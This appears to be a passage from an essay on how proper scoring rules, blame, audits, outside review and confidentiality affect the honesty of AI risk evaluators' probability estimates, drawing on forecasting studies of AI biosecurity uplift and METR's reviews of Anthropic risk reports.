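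Many other rules are strictly proper too, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that they differ in how strongly they reward gathering evidence. For the evaluator whose belief of 10% would move to 5% or 20% after another month of work, that month lowers her expected Brier penalty by 0.005. The logarithmic rule penalises her by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If both rules are scaled to give the same penalty for a report of 50%, the month lowers her expected penalty by nearly twice as much under the logarithmic rule. The drawback of the logarithmic rule is that the penalty for a single confident mistake has no upper limit.

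### Adding the score to existing blame

The proof assumes that the score is all the evaluator cares about. Suppose her managers already blame her nine times as heavily for misses as for false alarms, so that she reports 50% when she believes 10%. The company now adds a Brier penalty with k times the weight of the original false-alarm penalty. Misses then have a weight of 9 + k and false alarms a weight of 1 + k, so the ratio falls from 9 to (9 + k)/(1 + k). With k = 8 it is 17/9, and her best report is

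(17 × 0.1)/(17 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.9) = 1.7/9.8, or about 17%.

The table shows what she reports at other weights when she believes 10%:

| Weight of the Brier penalty (k) | Report if misses originally count 9 times as much | Report if they count 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 36% | 18% |
| 8 | 17% | 12% |
| 70 | 11% | 10.3% |

Scoring reduces the padding but never removes it, because the ratio stays above 1 however large k is. A company can tie a bonus closely to the Brier score, but the score would have to matter nearly eight times as much as the blame for a miss to bring the reported estimate down to 11%.

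If the company knew the miss weight was exactly 9, it could cancel the blame by adding a penalty of 8r² for false alarms only. Both errors would then have a weight of 9, and she would report 10%. But if the real weight was 3, the same correction would lower her report to 3.6%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies the related problem of an expert who cares what the decision-maker does with her forecast. It works out which payments keep her honest when the decision-maker fully knows her interests, and how far they can go wrong when he doesn't.

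Scoring is least able to deter an evaluator from misreporting to influence a decision when her estimate is near the decision threshold. Suppose she believes the probability is 18%, wants the company to add safeguards, and knows that it does so above 20%. Reporting 21% raises her expected Brier penalty by only 0.0009, from about 0.148. The company loses little from this exaggeration, because the two decisions are nearly equally good near the threshold. But researchers who use her numbers to compare models would wrongly think she had put the model above the threshold.

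Risk aversion can also distort reports. Suppose an evaluator's bonus, in thousands of dollars, is 1 minus her Brier penalty, and she values money by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. Her best report is about 17% when she believes the probability is 10%, and about 83% when she believes it is 90%, because moderate reports protect her from a very small bonus. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known remedy, which here means paying her the square of the original bonus formula. The company would need to know how she values money to use it.

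*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that even forecasting contests designed to reward honesty can give people reasons to misreport once they consider what their rivals are likely to know. A company would do better to pay each evaluator for her own score than to promote whoever comes first.

### Rare catastrophes and successful safeguards

Forecasts can be scored only against outcomes, and catastrophes seldom occur. If one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 3%, their Brier penalties for a year without one are 0.0001 and 0.0009, a difference too small to be a useful basis for bonuses. A single catastrophe would also cancel the advantage that the lower forecast had built up over 49 quiet years.

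Safeguards make estimates even harder to score because they change the outcome. Suppose an attack is 30% likely without safeguards and 2% likely with them, and the company installs them whenever the evaluator reports more than 10%. If she honestly reports 30%, the company installs the safeguards and her expected Brier penalty is 0.098. If she reports 11%, the company installs the same safeguards but her expected penalty is only 0.028, so the score rewards her for understating the danger.

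The company could ask for the probability of an attack without safeguards, but it could grade the answer only in cases where it installed no safeguards. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to the scoring of forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. In its model, the expected penalty from an audit rises as the report moves away from the forecaster's real belief, because large distortions are easier to detect. For AI evaluations, an audit would have to examine the evidence and reasoning, because the outcome reveals so little.

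### Questions that have answers

Evaluators can score forecasts of smaller events that bear on the danger and are over within months. These are examples for the invented Heron models:

| What to forecast | Example | What could spoil the score |
|---|---|---|
| The next model's result on a named test | "80% likely that Heron-3 succeeds in 20 to 45 of 100 attempts" | Staff change the test or the effort they put into it |
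| The outcome of a controlled trial | "60% likely that people with Heron-2 finish the task at least 1.5 times as often as people without it" | The trial has too few participants |
| The date a model reaches a threshold | "50% likely by the end of June" | The company chooses when to declare it |
| The gain from further elicitation | "80% likely that another month adds 3 to 9 points" | The forecaster does the extra work herself and stops early |

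The wording must specify details such as the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals, which changed GPT-6 Astra's laboratory score by 27 points.

Forecasts of elicitation gains are especially useful because they test a bias correction directly. The Heron-2 evaluators added 6 points to correct for weak elicitation. If a second team worked on the model for another month and gained 1 point, and gains were similarly small for the next few models, the evaluators should reduce the correction.

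A small problem with forecasting whether a model will reach a threshold by a deadline is that a "yes" is settled as soon as the model reaches it, but a "no" isn't settled until the deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that this gives forecasters who prefer earlier rewards a reason to misreport. They put more weight on the reward for "yes", and a proper scoring rule stops being proper when one outcome gets extra weight. If a "yes" would come a year before the deadline, a forecaster who believes it has a 10% chance and discounts rewards by 10% a year does best by reporting about 11%.

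A few dozen forecasts can be enough to detect large miscalibration. If an evaluator gives twenty ranges, each of which she considers 80% likely to contain the result, and only ten do, she was probably overconfident, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 0.3% of the time. This calculation assumes the twenty results are independent. If they all depend on one unexpectedly strong model, they are closer to a single test.

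An evaluator can forecast test results well and still pad her verdict on danger, because she could be blamed for a disaster if she underestimates the danger, but not if she misjudges a benchmark. But her forecasting record makes padding easier to spot. The 25% for Heron-2 follows from a distribution of success rates, which later tests can check. If an evaluator's test forecasts are well calibrated but her verdicts are always higher than those forecasts imply, someone should ask her to explain the difference.

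### What scored forecasts have found

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the 2028 chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

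Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. By April 2025, months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so. The forecast of the test result was wrong by at least five years, and anyone who relied on it would have introduced safeguards too late. Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate this way, because a year without an epidemic is very likely under either risk estimate.

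These experts predicted a late date, although people who feared missing a danger should have predicted an early one. But they were answering a survey and would not be blamed for a release.

Forecasters made the same kind of error in an earlier tournament. In 2022, they predicted AI's results on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The average Brier penalty on these forecasts is 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters, while answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. These three questions are among the tournament's notable surprises, out of 38 questions with known answers, so they don't represent its overall accuracy.

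Forecasters made the opposite error about practical help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results of the 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models came in. The trial, by the nonprofit Active Site, measured how many novices completed three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus:

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
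|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Padding is a poor explanation for most of the virologists' error. Their estimates were far too high even for novices without AI, so they had mainly overestimated what beginners can do in a laboratory. Their median estimates with and without AI differed by 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8.

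Only about five people succeeded without AI and about four with it. Even so, if the true success rate with AI were 27%, a result as low as 5.2% would be very unlikely.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and 9 raising it. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. Grading such forecasts well would require a trial with more participants, because in a group of about 77 people one extra success moves the result by 1.3 percentage points.

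Together these studies suggest that forecasters have been too slow to expect high test scores and too quick to expect that AI would help novices in a laboratory. Adjusting every estimate in the same direction would therefore make some of them worse.

### Reviewing the reasoning

Outside reviewers can check an estimate before the outcome is known. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed the argument and, in findings published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field.

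A reviewer who judged only the conclusion would have made Anthropic's method look better than it was. Suppose 19 out of 20 models are safe. A company that declares every model safe without testing any will be right 95% of the time, and a reviewer with good evidence will usually agree with it. They will disagree only about the dangerous model, where it matters most. Judging the argument separately can reveal the weakness in the method before it leads to a wrong conclusion.

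Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because models had saturated most of its automated tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

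Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to this summary in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

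Checking only the high answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 20 of 100 staff really believe the chance is above 50%, and one person in ten ticks the wrong box. The survey will show 26 high answers, 8 of them mistakes. If staff are interviewed only about high answers, those 8 mistakes are corrected but the 2 people who ticked the low box by mistake are missed, so the final count is 18 instead of 20.

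The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its introduction described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. Based on its own trials with software developers, it also doubted that staff could give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work. If staff answered in percentages, their calibration could at least be checked.

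In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew the same distinction in their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low but found that the report was not enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

METR also separated the level of risk from Anthropic's threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

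These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find faults in an argument, but not that review makes later estimates better calibrated. Reviewers also work under limits set by the companies. Anthropic could veto the reviews published in May and October, though it redacted nothing from them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

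Reviewers also need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. A probability with a date and a named test would be such a claim.

### Separate staff, confidentiality and blame

Having different people make the estimate and the decision removes one reason to pad the estimate, but the evidence for this separation comes from government budget forecasts and is mixed. Canada's dispute over an independent forecaster ended without clearly testing whether separation helps, and Britain's separate forecasting office has still made large errors. The British office publishes an annual account of its errors, which makes bias easier to find, and an AI company could do the same without creating a new department.

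The Anthropic survey gives some indirect support for keeping estimates confidential. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard. The concern is reasonable, but nobody measured the effect.

An outside body could collect the estimates before anyone discusses them, publish the numbers without names, and keep a private record of who gave each one. The company would see the range of opinion without knowing whom to pressure. When the results arrive, the outside body could tell each evaluator her score, which would be impossible if the estimates were fully anonymous.

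Protecting evaluators from blame addresses the cause of padding. If a company cut the miss weight from 9 to 3 and added the Brier penalty with k = 8, an evaluator who believes 10% would report 12% instead of 50%. The support for this remedy is theoretical, since none of the AI evaluations described here tested it. It also needs a rule for telling a well-reasoned miss from a careless one. After a disaster almost any reasoning looks careless, so before the outcome is known, the evaluator should record her evidence, her probability and the tests she left out, and an outside reviewer should assess that record. A company can promise not to dismiss her for a miss that passed such a review, but it cannot promise that a court won't hold her liable.
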